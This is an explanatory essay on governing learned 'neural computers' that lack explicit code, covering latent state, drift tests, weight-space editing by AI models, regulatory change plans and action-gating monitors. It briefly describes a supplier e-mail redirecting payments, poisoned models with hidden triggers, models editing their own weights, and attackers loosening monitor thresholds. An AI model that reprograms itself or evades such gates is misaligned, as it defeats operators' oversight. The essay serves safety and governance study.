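# Runtime governance of learned computers that have no explicit program

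## Computers whose behaviour is learned rather than programmed

A learned computer is a machine whose behaviour comes from a trained neural network rather than from instructions that programmers wrote. The network takes in the current screen and the user's latest action, updates an internal array of numbers, and generates the next screen from that array. Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2026), from Meta AI and the Saudi university KAUST, gave the idea its present form in *Neural Computers* and call the machine a "neural computer". They built two small prototypes, one of a command-line terminal and one of a desktop, and listed "runtime governance" among the problems they had not solved. They use the phrase loosely and tested no mechanism for it, but while such a machine runs, somebody has to keep its actions within bounds, find out what it is doing, and say who is responsible for the result.

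Much of the governance of an ordinary computer relies on its explicit program, a set of human-readable instructions that fix what the machine does and that people can inspect before it runs. If a firm's accounting package blocks payments above €10,000 without a second signature, a line in the package compares the amount with 10,000. A reviewer can find that line, test it, and look up who last changed it. Such review has limits, because an operating system runs to tens of millions of lines that nobody reads in full, and reviewed software often fails. Still, a reviewer can answer a specific question about the software by finding the relevant code, which isn't possible with a learned computer.

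### Weights, latent state and one step of the machine

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and its weights are the numbers used as multipliers. Training runs the network on recorded examples, measures how far its output is from the recording, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many thousands of these adjustments, the engineers usually freeze the weights, which then hold whatever the network has learned.

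Weights alone don't make a computer, because a computer has to carry things forward: which folder is open, what the user copied a minute ago. In a learned computer that job falls to the latent state, an array of numbers written $h_t$, where $t$ counts the steps. "Latent" means that the user never sees it, only the screens that come out of it. Zhuge and colleagues describe the whole machine with two functions, $F$ and $G$, which both get their weights from training. The first one updates the state:

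$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t, u_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current screen and $u_t$ is the user's action. The second function produces the next screen from the updated state:

$$x_{t+1} \sim G(h_t)$$

The sign $\sim$ means that $G$ gives a probability for each possible next screen, and the machine picks a screen at random according to those probabilities.

For example, a user creates two files, `report.txt` and `budget.txt`, in a simulated terminal, and the commands later scroll off the screen. The user then types `ls`, which lists a folder's contents, and presses Enter. At this step, $x_t$ is a picture of the terminal with `ls` on its last line, $u_t$ is the Enter key, and $h_{t-1}$ holds whatever trace the earlier commands left. $F$ combines the three into a new array, $h_t$. If training went well, $G$ then puts most of the probability on pictures that show the two file names under the command.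 The machine samples a picture from this distribution, displays it, and uses it as $x_{t+1}$.

On an ordinary computer, `ls` makes the operating system look up a directory on a disk. The learned computer has no directory, and it draws these file names because its calculations made a screen containing them likely. If its state had lost the information about `budget.txt`, it would draw an equally crisp screen with only one file on it.

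Rivard, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *NeuralOS*, built a forerunner of the learned computer that simulates a Linux desktop. They tested its memory by creating a folder, closing the file manager and reopening it later. The folder was still there in 62% of trials after 256 frames, about 17 seconds at the speed of the training recordings, and in 52% after only 64 frames, so the losses don't simply grow with time. This is a good result for machine learning, since the training examples of this task had covered a delay of just 8 frames, but a file system that lost folders this often would be unusable.

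### What stands in for the program

A learned computer does have a program in a way, but it is spread over several things. The weights resemble a processor together with its operating system, since they fix how any input changes any state. The latent state resembles loaded software. In their formal argument, Zhuge and colleagues treat a network with fixed weights as a different computing machine for each state of its memory, so programming it means finding inputs that bring it into the desired state. The user's inputs therefore play the role of source code. They expect prompts, demonstrations and constraints to work alongside code as ways to install a routine that the machine keeps and reuses, or an installed capability.

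The computer also contains ordinary code that carries out the multiplications. A reviewer can read all of it and learn nothing about payments, because the same code would run whatever the computer had been trained to do.

A rule in source code is written in a particular place, but in a network the size of NeuralOS, with about 2.5 billion weights, a single behaviour generally depends on a great many weights, and each weight contributes to many behaviours. Researchers have ways of interpreting the weights, but these give evidence about what the network represents, which is weaker than a text that determines what it will do.

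The latent state poses a different problem, because an inspector can copy it exactly and still have no way to interpret it. In *Persistent Computational State*, Lin (2026) worked with three world models, networks that predict how a scene develops in response to actions. For each one, Lin saved the part of the running state that software cannot recompute, diverted the model, and then restored the saved state. The model then continued exactly as it had in an uninterrupted run. The saved data ranged from 185 kilobytes to about 1.67 gigabytes.

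People can read the user's inputs, but no definition fixes their effect in advance, as the definition of a programming language does for `if amount > 10000`. How the sentence "ask me before paying large invoices" changes the state $h_t$ depends on the training data and on everything the state already contains.

When Rivard and colleagues trained their network only on recordings of an AI agent using the desktop, it learned that moving the cursor towards a window's close button closes the window, even without a click. Presumably the agent rarely moved the cursor there without clicking. Nobody wrote that rule or could have found it by reading code, because there was no program to read. The team dealt with the fault by adding recordings of random mouse movement.

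### Four kinds of system

Zhuge and colleagues compare their machine with conventional computers, AI agents and world models. An end-to-end driving network is a more useful comparison for governance than a world model, because cars that run on one are already on the road. In 2024 Tesla replaced some 300,000 lines of hand-written C++ with a single network that turns camera images into driving commands.

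| System | Location of the behaviour | Location of the executable state | What an inspector can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional computer | Explicit programs | Memory and files with defined formats | Source code, files, running processes, permissions |
| Language-model agent | Model weights, prompts and the code of its tools | Mostly outside the model, in files, databases and the text of the session | Prompts, requests to tools, the tools' code and results |
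| End-to-end driving network | Weights | A short internal memory; the road holds the rest | Camera images, driving commands, the surrounding software |
| Learned computer | Weights, plus capabilities installed in the state | The latent state | Inputs, generated screens, and the state as bare numbers |

The agent row matters most, since agents supply much of the evidence about governing learned systems. The survey *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) divides such systems into a "probabilistic execution plane", where the model generates, and a "deterministic control plane", where ordinary software handles scheduling and permissions. To delete a file, the model must emit a request, which conventional code carries out or refuses. Zhuge and colleagues want to remove this separation because they hope one network can do the work of both planes. Findings about agents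 probably apply to a learned computer wherever its actions still pass through outside software, but probably offer little evidence about events that stay inside the latent state.

The driving network can lose track of a parked van and find it again in the next camera image, but a learned computer has no outside source from which to restore a lost file that existed only in $h_t$.

### What the prototypes can do

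Zhuge and colleagues started from Wan2.1, an existing video generator, and trained it further on recordings of computers in use. The network received only what a person at the keyboard would see and do, never the internal state of the recorded programs. For the terminal, they cut about 1,100 hours of public recordings into 823,989 clips of about five seconds each, and trained a separate model on about 128,000 scripted sessions. For the desktop, they recorded roughly 1,400 hours of random mouse and keyboard activity and 110 hours in which Anthropic's model Claude pursued goals. The recordings of Claude produced the better simulation. In these prototypes, the latent state is the compressed video that the generator works on.

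The terminal prototype draws convincing terminals. When the team ran text-recognition software over its screens from the scripted sessions, 54% of the characters and 31% of the complete lines matched the real screens, up from 3% and 1% before training. That is real progress for a video generator, but at this accuracy it could easily get an account number wrong.

On the desktop, cursor accuracy reached 98.7% only when the team drew the cursor at each recorded position and fed these drawings to the network as a reference alongside the video. When the network received the cursor's position as coordinates, accuracy was 8.7%, and a richer encoding of the coordinates raised it to 13.5%. So the network reproduces a cursor well when it gets a picture of where the cursor belongs. Zhuge and colleagues take the result as evidence that such local control is learnable "under explicit supervision in controlled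 settings", which seems about right.

On 100 arithmetic problems typed into the simulated terminal, the prototype displayed the right answer 4% of the time. Google's Veo 3.1 video generator scored 2% and OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 71%, though Zhuge and colleagues could only guess why Sora 2 did so well. When they reworded the prompts without changing the network, the prototype's score rose to 83%. They interpret the gain as a sign that the machine can be steered and faithfully displays what the prompt supplies, rather than as evidence that it could do the arithmetic all along. About half of the arithmetic captions in the training data contained the answer, and a reworded prompt can include strong hints or even a result that another system worked out. Someone overseeing such a machine therefore can't tell from a correct sum on the screen where the calculation took place.

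All of these tests used recorded prompts and mouse movements, so nobody looked at a generated screen and decided what to click next. In real use, a wrong screen leads to a wrong click, which leads to another screen that the training data may not have covered. The tests provide no evidence about how the prototypes would perform in that situation. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 456*, Clark called the work mostly conceptual and compared the prototypes to the Wright brothers before takeoff.

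NeuralOS is older but ran live, at 18 frames a second on a single graphics processor. A recurrent network (one that feeds its own previous state back in at each step) keeps the state, and a second network draws the screen. Rivard and colleagues sorted the moments when the screen changes substantially into 73 types, and NeuralOS produced the right type 37.7% of the time. Always guessing the most common type would have scored 1.4%, and some of the errors were only in timing. Rivard and colleagues also taught NeuralOS to run the game Doom, which was never installed on the recorded machines, by splicing game footage into desktop recordings, so the version it runs has no code. A month earlier, *Simulating a neural operating system with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite* (Shin, Eslami and Sewak, 2025) had presented a Google prototype in which a language model generates each screen of a simulated operating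 system.

Later in 2026 several groups went further, mostly by separating what Zhuge and colleagues wanted to unite. *Solaris* (Alaluf, Geyer and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from the company Runway that generates an interface frame by frame in response to live clicks. A separate language model holds the state of the session and tells the video model, in text, what each action should mean, so the same drag across the same picture can zoom in on a wrist or measure a hand. This separation helps an inspector, who can at least read the text that passes between the two models. In Runway's own study, participants judged that Solaris followed an instruction better than a coded interface in 62% of comparisons, and that the coded interface did better in 25%. Alaluf and colleagues list legible text, long sessions and trust as open problems, and note that in commercial use a convincing wrong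 answer is worse than none.

Microsoft developers took a similar approach with VibeOS, which they demonstrated at the company's Build conference in 2026. According to GeekWeek's *Microsoft pokazał system bez kodu i aplikacji. Wszystko jest halucynacją AI*, a Polish news report, Claude generates the system's applications on the spot, including a calculator with no source code. The whole system comes as a 1.3-gigabyte virtual machine, which presumably contains much conventional software.

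Two other papers bear more directly on oversight. *GUI-CC* (2026) is a benchmark for simulated phone interfaces. It feeds each predicted screen back in as the next starting point, with an AI agent acting on the result, so it covers some of what logged inputs leave out. *A Symbolic Neural CPU for Quantization-Simulated Writeback and Interpretable Program Execution* (2026) proposes a different design in which the part that executes instructions is learned but stays auditable. This is still a research direction, but if it scaled up to a whole computer, it would remove much of the difficulty of reading the state.

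### What explicit code contributes to governance

Suppose a firm runs its back office on a learned computer. The machine can read the firm's shared files, send e-mail from its addresses and make payments from its bank account, and the staff have taught it by demonstration to pay suppliers' invoices every Friday. The firm is the operator, the organisation that uses the machine and sets its permissions. Nobody has built such an office computer. The prototypes output only pictures, which Rivard and colleagues count as a benefit because other AI agents can practise in NeuralOS without issuing real commands. The office computer's outputs, by contrast, would reach a mail server and a bank.

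Explicit code helps most visibly with controlling actions. A reviewer of a conventional payment program can list every place in it that sends money. To open a file, the program must also go through the operating system, which checks whether it has permission. The office computer has no code in which a reviewer could find the places that send money. A gate, a component outside the learned computer that allows or blocks each proposed action, can still check e-mails and payments where they leave the machine. Activity inside the machine is harder to control. As Lin and colleagues explain, a conventional operating system gives each running program its own region of memory and keeps the others out, so the mail program cannot read the payroll program's data. A single latent state has no such separation, so once the salary file has passed through $h_t$, its contents may affect any later e-mail without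 a request for permission.

Auditing the runtime state also depends on explicit code, though people notice this less. Conventional software stores its state under names and in formats that somebody defined, so an administrator can ask which payments are waiting and get a dependable answer. An auditor of the office computer has only the screen and $h_t$ to inspect. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models follow changes on a desktop, treats a screenshot as only a rendering of a larger hidden state. For example, a saved and an unsaved file may differ on screen by one character in the title bar. The user of an ordinary desktop can check the disk to see whether the file was saved. When the office computer displays "payment sent", the words are just part of an image that $G$ made probable, and the firm would have to ask its bank whether the payment was made.

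Accountability for programmed software relies on records that developers create almost as a by-product of writing code. Version-control software stores who wrote each line, who approved it and when, so an investigator can often trace a wrong payment to a particular change and the person who decided on it. When a learned office computer pays an invoice twice, the cause may lie with the engineers who chose the training recordings, the employee whose Friday demonstration included an unusual case, or a supplier whose oddly worded e-mail changed the machine's state. Zhuge and colleagues propose a run/update contract, under which ordinary use must not change lasting behaviour and every lasting change must be an explicit update. If a machine followed this contract, the investigator could at least rule out the supplier's e-mail as the source of a lasting change. The cause could still lie with the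 engineers or the employee, though neither wrote an instruction to pay twice.

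## Separating use of the machine from changes to it

An ordinary computer satisfies the run/update contract with almost no extra work. Opening a spreadsheet doesn't rewrite the spreadsheet program, and an administrator can see and refuse the installation of a new version. A learned computer doesn't have this separation by default. Every click and invoice changes the latent state $h_t$, which also holds the routines that staff have taught the machine.

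### What the contract asks for

Zhuge and colleagues want builders to draw boundaries around state, updates and evidence. The state boundary determines what persists between tasks, for example whether bank details the office computer read on Monday are still in its memory on Friday. The update boundary determines what counts as reprogramming. If an employee remarks that a supplier now gets paid after 60 days, the remark might change the payment routine permanently or apply only to the invoice on the screen, and the firm needs to know which. The evidence boundary determines what the firm can later replay, compare or roll back.

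They give no procedure for drawing any of these boundaries, but they do describe success. A machine that has learned a routine for responding to security incidents should reuse it on later alerts instead of working it out again each time.

The prototypes are a long way from this, by the lead author's account. In *Neural Computer*, a personal essay from April 2026, Zhuge writes that they keep their behaviour consistent "only locally in controlled settings". Zhuge also imagines a mature machine that practises and tests itself without user input and turns the useful results into new capabilities, but adds that the whole update path must stay governable. This practice fits awkwardly into the contract because it is neither ordinary use nor an instruction from anyone. The safest treatment is probably to count its results as a proposed update, which stays out of service until somebody has tested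 it.

### Behaviour consistency as a testable condition

Zhuge and colleagues call the underlying requirement behaviour consistency, meaning that the machine must preserve its function unless somebody explicitly reprograms it. Their formal version is much weaker. It requires only that, for each state of the memory, at least one input runs the machine without changing its function. A machine could meet this condition even if every invoice altered its function slightly, as long as tapping the Shift key did not. Their plain-language version is closer to what an operator needs, because it covers ordinary use in general and requires behaviour to be reproducible within a version and long-run drift to be measurable.

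The useful meaning of "function" here is the way the machine carries out an installed routine, apart from differences due to facts it is supposed to store. If the word meant $F$ and $G$ with their weights frozen, nothing a user does could change the function, and the contract would hold trivially even for a machine that had started paying the wrong supplier. If it meant whatever the machine does in response to a given input, saving a file would break the contract, because `ls` would then list one more name.

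An engineer could write that down as follows. Let $h^{*}$ be the latent state at the moment the firm approves the payment routine, and let $h^{*}_{u}$ be the state after the machine has gone on to process a series of ordinary inputs $u$. Let $q$ be a test invoice that comes with every fact needed to handle it, and let $P(a \mid q, h)$ be the probability that the machine takes action $a$ on that invoice when it starts from state $h$. A fixed version of the machine is consistent if

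$$P(a \mid q, h^{*}_{u}) = P(a \mid q, h^{*})$$

for every action $a$, every test invoice $q$ and every ordinary series $u$.

The condition compares probabilities because two runs of an unchanged machine can differ. Each test invoice must carry its own facts because a good payment routine does not pay the same invoice twice. Its action properly depends on what is in the machine's memory, so a fair test has to include the earlier payment in the test case. No firm can try every possible series of inputs, so it can only estimate how far its machine is from meeting the condition.

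### Why a single latent state makes this hard

Conventional computers also keep programs and data in the same memory chips. The operating system marks some regions as code that programs may run but not overwrite, and the processor enforces the marks. The numbers in $h_t$ have no such marks, and the same numbers may well hold both working memory and installed capability, so that recording a new fact slightly alters a routine.

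Inputs also don't arrive sorted into data and instructions. Suppose a supplier's e-mail reads: "Our bank details have changed. Please use the new account for this and all future invoices." The office computer has to read the message as data, because the account number may be correct and the payment depends on it. But the message is also an instruction about every later payment, and a fraudster could have written it. A filter that removed everything resembling an instruction would remove much of the firm's real correspondence.

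Behaviour at a single moment doesn't show whether an input was used once or has reprogrammed the machine. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), a language model averaged 0.3% on six small tasks, such as giving antonyms or capital cities, and 89.3% when its prompt included 16 worked examples. When Claude Opus 5.5 instead edited the model's weights to produce the same behaviour without examples, the average was 90.4%. Someone who saw only the answers could hardly tell the temporary change from the permanent one.

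With today's language models, it soon becomes clear whether someone has changed the model or only used it. MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* explains that a model's weights stay fixed after deployment, and that what it picks up from a prompt disappears before the next conversation. A learned computer is meant to keep its latent state, so a prompt's effect may never disappear.

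An operator could enforce the contract by restoring the approved state before every task, much as Lin saved and restored world models. Ordinary use then couldn't change the payment routine. The machine would also lose its record of every invoice it had paid, unless the firm kept those facts in a conventional database and fed them back in. This is probably a good trade-off for a payment routine, but it gives up the single learned memory that motivated the design.

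Zhuge and colleagues put their hope in gating, as in LSTM networks. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network from 1997 with a protected memory, $c_t$. In its usual modern form, the memory changes by the rule

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$

where $\tilde{c}_t$ is new content that the network proposes to store and $\odot$ multiplies the arrays entry by entry. The entries of $f_t$ and $i_t$ lie between 0 and 1, and these are the LSTM's gates. (They sit inside the network, unlike the outside gate that checks a payment before it leaves the machine.) When $f_t$ is 1 and $i_t$ is 0, the old memory passes through untouched. So a network might learn to hold an installed routine behind closed gates during use, and open them only for an update.

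None of their experiments tests this hypothesis. There are at least two reasons to doubt that ordinary LSTM gates would be enough. The first is that they rarely reach exactly 0 or 1. If the forget gate $f_t$ is 0.9999 at every step and nothing refreshes the memory, 90% of a stored value survives 1,000 steps and 37% survives 10,000. At NeuralOS's 18 frames a second, 10,000 steps take about nine minutes. A trained network may learn to refresh what it stores, but the routine then depends on exact refreshing.

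The other doubt is about what controls the gates. An LSTM calculates them from the current input and its own previous state, so the supplier's e-mail would affect whether it is itself treated as an update. A designer could instead tie the gates to a switch outside the network that only authorised staff can operate. This would protect only the stored routine. The e-mail would still enter working memory, and from there it could redirect a payment without changing the routine.

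The nearest experimental evidence for gating comes from language models. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had an AI agent add new modules to two small models, behind gates that are exactly zero unless a particular kind of prompt appears. With modules for six reasoning tasks installed together, each model's predictions on about a million tokens (word fragments) of unrelated text and its responses to 15,845 questions from other tests were identical to those of the unmodified model. Of 45 modules tested individually, 4 had small side effects, and an input that closely resembles the intended task can still open a gate. So hard gates can almost entirely prevent a new capability from interfering with old ones. But these models don't carry a changing state from one task to the next, so it is still unknown whether a gated routine would survive months of use in a machine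 that does.

### Measuring drift after 1,000 ordinary tasks

Suppose the firm approves its payment routine after the machine has processed 1,000 different test invoices in a sandbox, where no money moves. The firm saves the invoices, the machine's actions and a snapshot of the approved state. Staff then use the machine for 1,000 ordinary tasks, including e-mails, spreadsheets and some real payments. Afterwards, an engineer copies the machine's current state and runs the copy on the same test invoices, restoring the copy before each invoice so that it doesn't learn from the test.

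A simple measure of drift is the share of test invoices on which the action changed:

$$D = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[a'_i \neq a_i\right]$$

Here $m$ is the number of invoices, $a_i$ is the approved machine's action on invoice $i$, and $a'_i$ is the machine's action on the same invoice after the 1,000 tasks. The bracket equals 1 when the two actions differ and 0 otherwise. An action includes the payee, the amount, the date and whether the machine requested a second signature.

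Counting changed actions catches things that an accuracy score misses. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, compare a model before and after an edit by giving both versions the same problems and averaging the differences in score. With one run per problem, their estimate and its standard error are

$$\hat{\delta} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} (d_i - \hat{\delta})^2}{m(m-1)}}$$

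where $d_i$ is +1 if problem $i$ turned from wrong to right, −1 if it turned from right to wrong, and 0 if the grade stayed the same. Say that the approved office computer handled 990 of the invoices correctly, and that after the 1,000 tasks 12 have turned from right to wrong and 7 from wrong to right. Accuracy has slipped from 99.0% to 98.5%, with a standard error of 0.44 points, so the fall could easily be chance. Yet the machine now treats 19 invoices differently, which makes $D$ at least 1.9%.

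Some of that disagreement is randomness in the output. To find out how much, the engineer runs the approved snapshot a second time and counts how often it disagrees with its first run. If the two runs disagree on 0.4% of invoices, then a rate of 1.9% suggests a real change.

An acceptance threshold could then let $D$ exceed this natural disagreement by at most one percentage point, and forbid payments to unapproved accounts and payments above €10,000 that lack a second signature. The machine in the example exceeds the first limit by half a point, so the firm would either return to the approved snapshot or review the changed behaviour as a proposed update. Both limits are illustrative, as no standard exists for learned computers, and a firm with larger payments would want stricter ones.

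Even a perfect test result doesn't rule out errors. If none of 1,000 test invoices is paid to an unapproved account, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. For a firm that pays 50 invoices a week, that could mean up to about eight misdirected payments a year. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 test invoices. That is feasible in a sandbox, but the bound holds only if the test invoices resemble those the firm will actually receive.

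Comparing the two latent states directly is a poor substitute for using the invoices, because the state changes constantly even in a machine that works properly, and the same behaviour can move around inside a network. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed 169 constructs of the Python language through the training of a code model. For 16 of them, where grammar fixes the next symbol, performance levelled off within the first 4% of training, but the set of neurons that carried each of the 169 constructs was still changing at the end. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) studied a recurrent network, which is closer to a learned computer. The similarity between the network's internal trajectories on the same kind of trial fell to 0.59 as it learned further tasks, even though it kept rehearsing the old ones. Both results concern networks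 in training rather than in use, but they suggest that measuring the distance between $h^{*}$ and the later state would raise many false alarms.

The content of the ordinary tasks matters a great deal. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) counts how many parameters of an agent's tool calls change when an agent with persistent memory can see its stored memories. Few changed when the memories were neutral, but many did when the memories were biased. This happened in every model tested, and the effect persisted when only a small fraction of the retrieved memories was biased. If the firm's 1,000 tasks are all neutral, it can therefore infer little from a low value of $D$ about what a pushy supplier could do. A single e-mail might also change the treatment of only one supplier, and a test suite with no invoice from that supplier would miss the change.

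A single check at the end also can't show when the change happened. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, stores the agent's context at several points in a long session and tests the same model from each one. A firm could do the same after 100, 300 and 1,000 tasks, and then look for the cause in the tasks between the last check before the change and the first check after it.

Reversing an update may not undo the drift that followed it. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), an agent received an edited description of itself, built up 50 items of memory under it, and then got its original description back. Its behaviour remained almost as far from the starting point as before the reversal. The paper's preferred explanation is that the memories carried the change forward, though it notes that its measure of distance also picks up changes of topic. If that explanation is right, undoing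 the drift also requires rolling back everything the machine accumulated under the update.

Bhardwaj, in *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (2026), tries to limit drift in language-model agents while they run. Each contract has four parts, written $C = (P, I, G, R)$: preconditions, invariants that must always hold, governance rules, and a recovery procedure for when behaviour strays. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes the outcome as probabilistic guarantees of compliance together with a "Drift Bounds Theorem". The reasoning behind the bound is short. If behaviour drifts at a rate $\alpha$, and recovery removes drift at a rate $\gamma$ times the amount that has built up, then expected drift $D$ changes at the rate $\alpha - \gamma D$. It stops growing when

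$$D^{*} = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}$$

so an agent that drifts by 0.02 per session and loses a fifth of its accumulated drift each session settles at 0.1. (Bhardwaj's $D$ is a score of departure from the contract, and differs from the share of changed actions above.)

The bound is only as reliable as the two rates, which describe slow, steady drift. The supplier's e-mail could change the machine in one step, and recovery can work only on drift that a monitor detects. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) raises a more serious objection: if recovery means relaxing a threshold after a violation, an attacker can provoke violations until the threshold is loose enough. Blocking a legitimate payment causes a delay that a human can end, but money that has left the bank may be gone, so the paper argues that a system should never loosen its own limits.

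*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) separates blocking bad actions from certifying how often an agent keeps to its contract. An agent that never breaks its hard limits can still drift on softer ones. The office computer could stay within the €10,000 limit every time but gradually start paying suppliers three weeks early.

### Updates without a training run

An update boundary requires a definition of what counts as an update. That definition has to cover more than new code and new training runs, because a lasting change can be made without either. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra can directly read and edit the weights of other networks, which they call weight-space programming.

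IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, describes the researchers' best-known experiment, in which Astra repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open language model that tended to get stuck repeating itself on mathematics problems. At first, 85 of the model's 96 answers hit the length limit. Astra traced the loops to a pattern produced by two of the model's layers and weakened it by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The model's score on the MATH-500 test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

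Astra did not use gradient descent, the usual method of training, but it did use Python to inspect and edit the weights, along with practice problems and up to 50 rounds of running the model. Saying that one model improved another "without code or training data" would therefore overstate the result. The edited model also largely had the skill already. On a different small model that rarely looped, the best edit raised the score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) cautions that an edit which raises a benchmark score may come from search rather than from any understanding of the network.

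For governance, the edit's side effect matters more than the mathematics. The same edit raised the model's score on a test of following instructions from 21.0% to 62.3%. The side effect happened to be welcome, but it shows that changing about one weight in 6,000 to fix one fault can transform other behaviour, so an operator can't judge the importance of an update by its size.

Astra can also write small networks from scratch, and for these the phrase "without code or training data" is nearly accurate. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) gave it the rules and source code of the video game Breakout and asked for 20,486 weights in a single reply, with no tools. Three networks written this way scored 514, 550 and 307, in line with the 517 the MIT group reported. Two AI models then independently translated one network back into Python, and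 both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

That is encouraging because a reviewer could read an update in this form. It works because Astra first designs a set of rules and then expresses them in weights. Its networks averaged 50% on handwritten digits, which no short set of rules captures, against 97% for a trained network. Reading the weights of trained models is also much harder. Goworek and colleagues found that Astra could pick out a small language model poisoned during training in 10 of 10 runs, and one poisoned afterwards in 7 of 10. However, it never found the phrase that triggered the bad behaviour or described the behaviour.

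Fan and colleagues let models edit their own weights. Each model could inspect its weights and its graded answers, run itself a limited number of times and write new values, but all training was blocked. The best edit by a model with 27 billion weights raised its accuracy on unseen problems by 6.6 percentage points. A 9-billion-weight model from the same family submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero, even though it had run 18 tests of its own edits. In a later version of the procedure, separate software tested each edit once on reserved problems. The 27-billion-weight model still made the final decision, and it withdrew in five of eight sessions. An operator would want to control both the test and the final decision.

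Such editing is still unreliable. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested AI agents on 42 weight-editing tasks. The agents could write working control networks, but they could not yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a hard one. These results are in slight tension with the successes above, which came from particular models, faults and budgets. Installed routines can also be fragile. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026), a network that an AI had written to play a game lost most of its success after a single standard training update. An operator should therefore rerun the tests for every installed routine after any update, even one aimed at something else.

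This suggests defining an update by what changes rather than by how somebody changed it. For weights, this is straightforward because a firm can compare cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if any number in the file changes. Rivadeneira Quintero's system registers every edit with its hash and its predecessor's hash, so that an operator can reverse it. All 45 finished modules of the main stage had identical fingerprints when rebuilt on a different machine. If the office computer's weights no longer match the approved fingerprint, somebody has updated them, whether by training, by hand or with an AI's help. The method fails for $h_t$, which changes at every step by design, so the firm has to rely on drift tests there.

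### Changes that regulators approve in advance

US medical-device law already has a version of the update boundary. Software that detects a disease in scans gets better with more data, but a manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised device must normally get a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

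In guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks for three documents. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including how the changes may affect one another. If a retrained model doesn't meet its criteria, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

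In February 2020, before the statute was enacted, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff capture usable ultrasound images of the heart, together with a plan for future changes to its algorithms. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 entries in 2025, and the great majority of them had reached the market without such a plan.

The office computer's operator could use the same format. A plan might allow the payment routine to learn new invoice layouts, require the 1,000-invoice test after each such update, specify the limits on $D$, and assess whether a new layout could cause errors in account numbers. Adding a new payment method would fall outside the plan and need fresh approval. It would be harder to define what is being approved. A typical learned device has fixed weights that change only when the manufacturer releases a new version. A learned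 computer whose state keeps changing in use has no fixed version to approve, unless the separation between use and update already works.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements). The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which it was assessed. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial, which is similar to the American plan.

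One advantage of the European definition for learned computers is that it can apply even when nobody has performed an update. On a natural reading, it would cover unplanned drift that takes a high-risk system out of compliance, although the operator would have to measure the drift to know it had happened. Whether the Act's rules apply also depends on what the computer is used for. Paying invoices is probably not a high-risk use, but screening job applications is, so the same computer could come under these rules on the day an employee teaches it to sort CVs.

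## Checking actions before they take effect

A firm can learn from drift tests and approved change plans how often its office computer is likely to go wrong, but neither can stop a particular bad payment. To do that, the firm needs a gate between the computer and the bank, the mail server and everything else the computer can affect.

Each time the machine proposes an action, such as a payment of €8,000, the gate adds it to the end of the trace, the ordered record of the machine's inputs and actions so far. The gate then checks the longer trace against a policy, a stated rule that separates permitted traces from forbidden ones. If the longer trace is permitted, the gate sends the payment to the bank and keeps the longer trace. If not, it discards the payment and leaves the trace as it was.

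The gate needs the trace because steps that are harmless on their own can add up to a harmful sequence. The office computer has good reasons to read the salary file and to e-mail suppliers, but an e-mail to a supplier just after it has read the salary file could leak salary data. A gate that checked each action separately could prevent this only by blocking all access to salaries or all e-mail.

### What a monitor can enforce

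In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) considered monitors that see each step of a program just before it happens and can stop the program, but have no other information about it. He showed that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are policies whose every violation happens at a definite point in a trace and can't be repaired by anything later.

The argument is short. A monitor sees one run at a time, so the policy has to judge each run by itself, whatever the program might have done in other runs. The monitor can't see the future either. If it let a forbidden beginning pass in the hope that later steps would put things right, the program might stop there and the violation would stand. And a monitor that is ever going to reject a run must do so after a finite number of steps. Together these conditions give the definition of a safety property:

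$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \sigma_{\le i}\,\tau \notin P$$

Here $P$ is the set of permitted runs, $\sigma$ is any run, $\sigma_{\le i}$ is its first $i$ steps, and $\tau$ is any continuation. In words, every forbidden run has a beginning that no continuation can turn into a permitted run.

Schneider describes these policies with small state machines. The one for "no send after a file read" has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". The monitor starts in the first state, where it allows every action, and moves to the second when the program reads a file. It then stays there and allows everything except sending a message. One bit of memory is therefore enough to enforce the rule for as long as the program runs.

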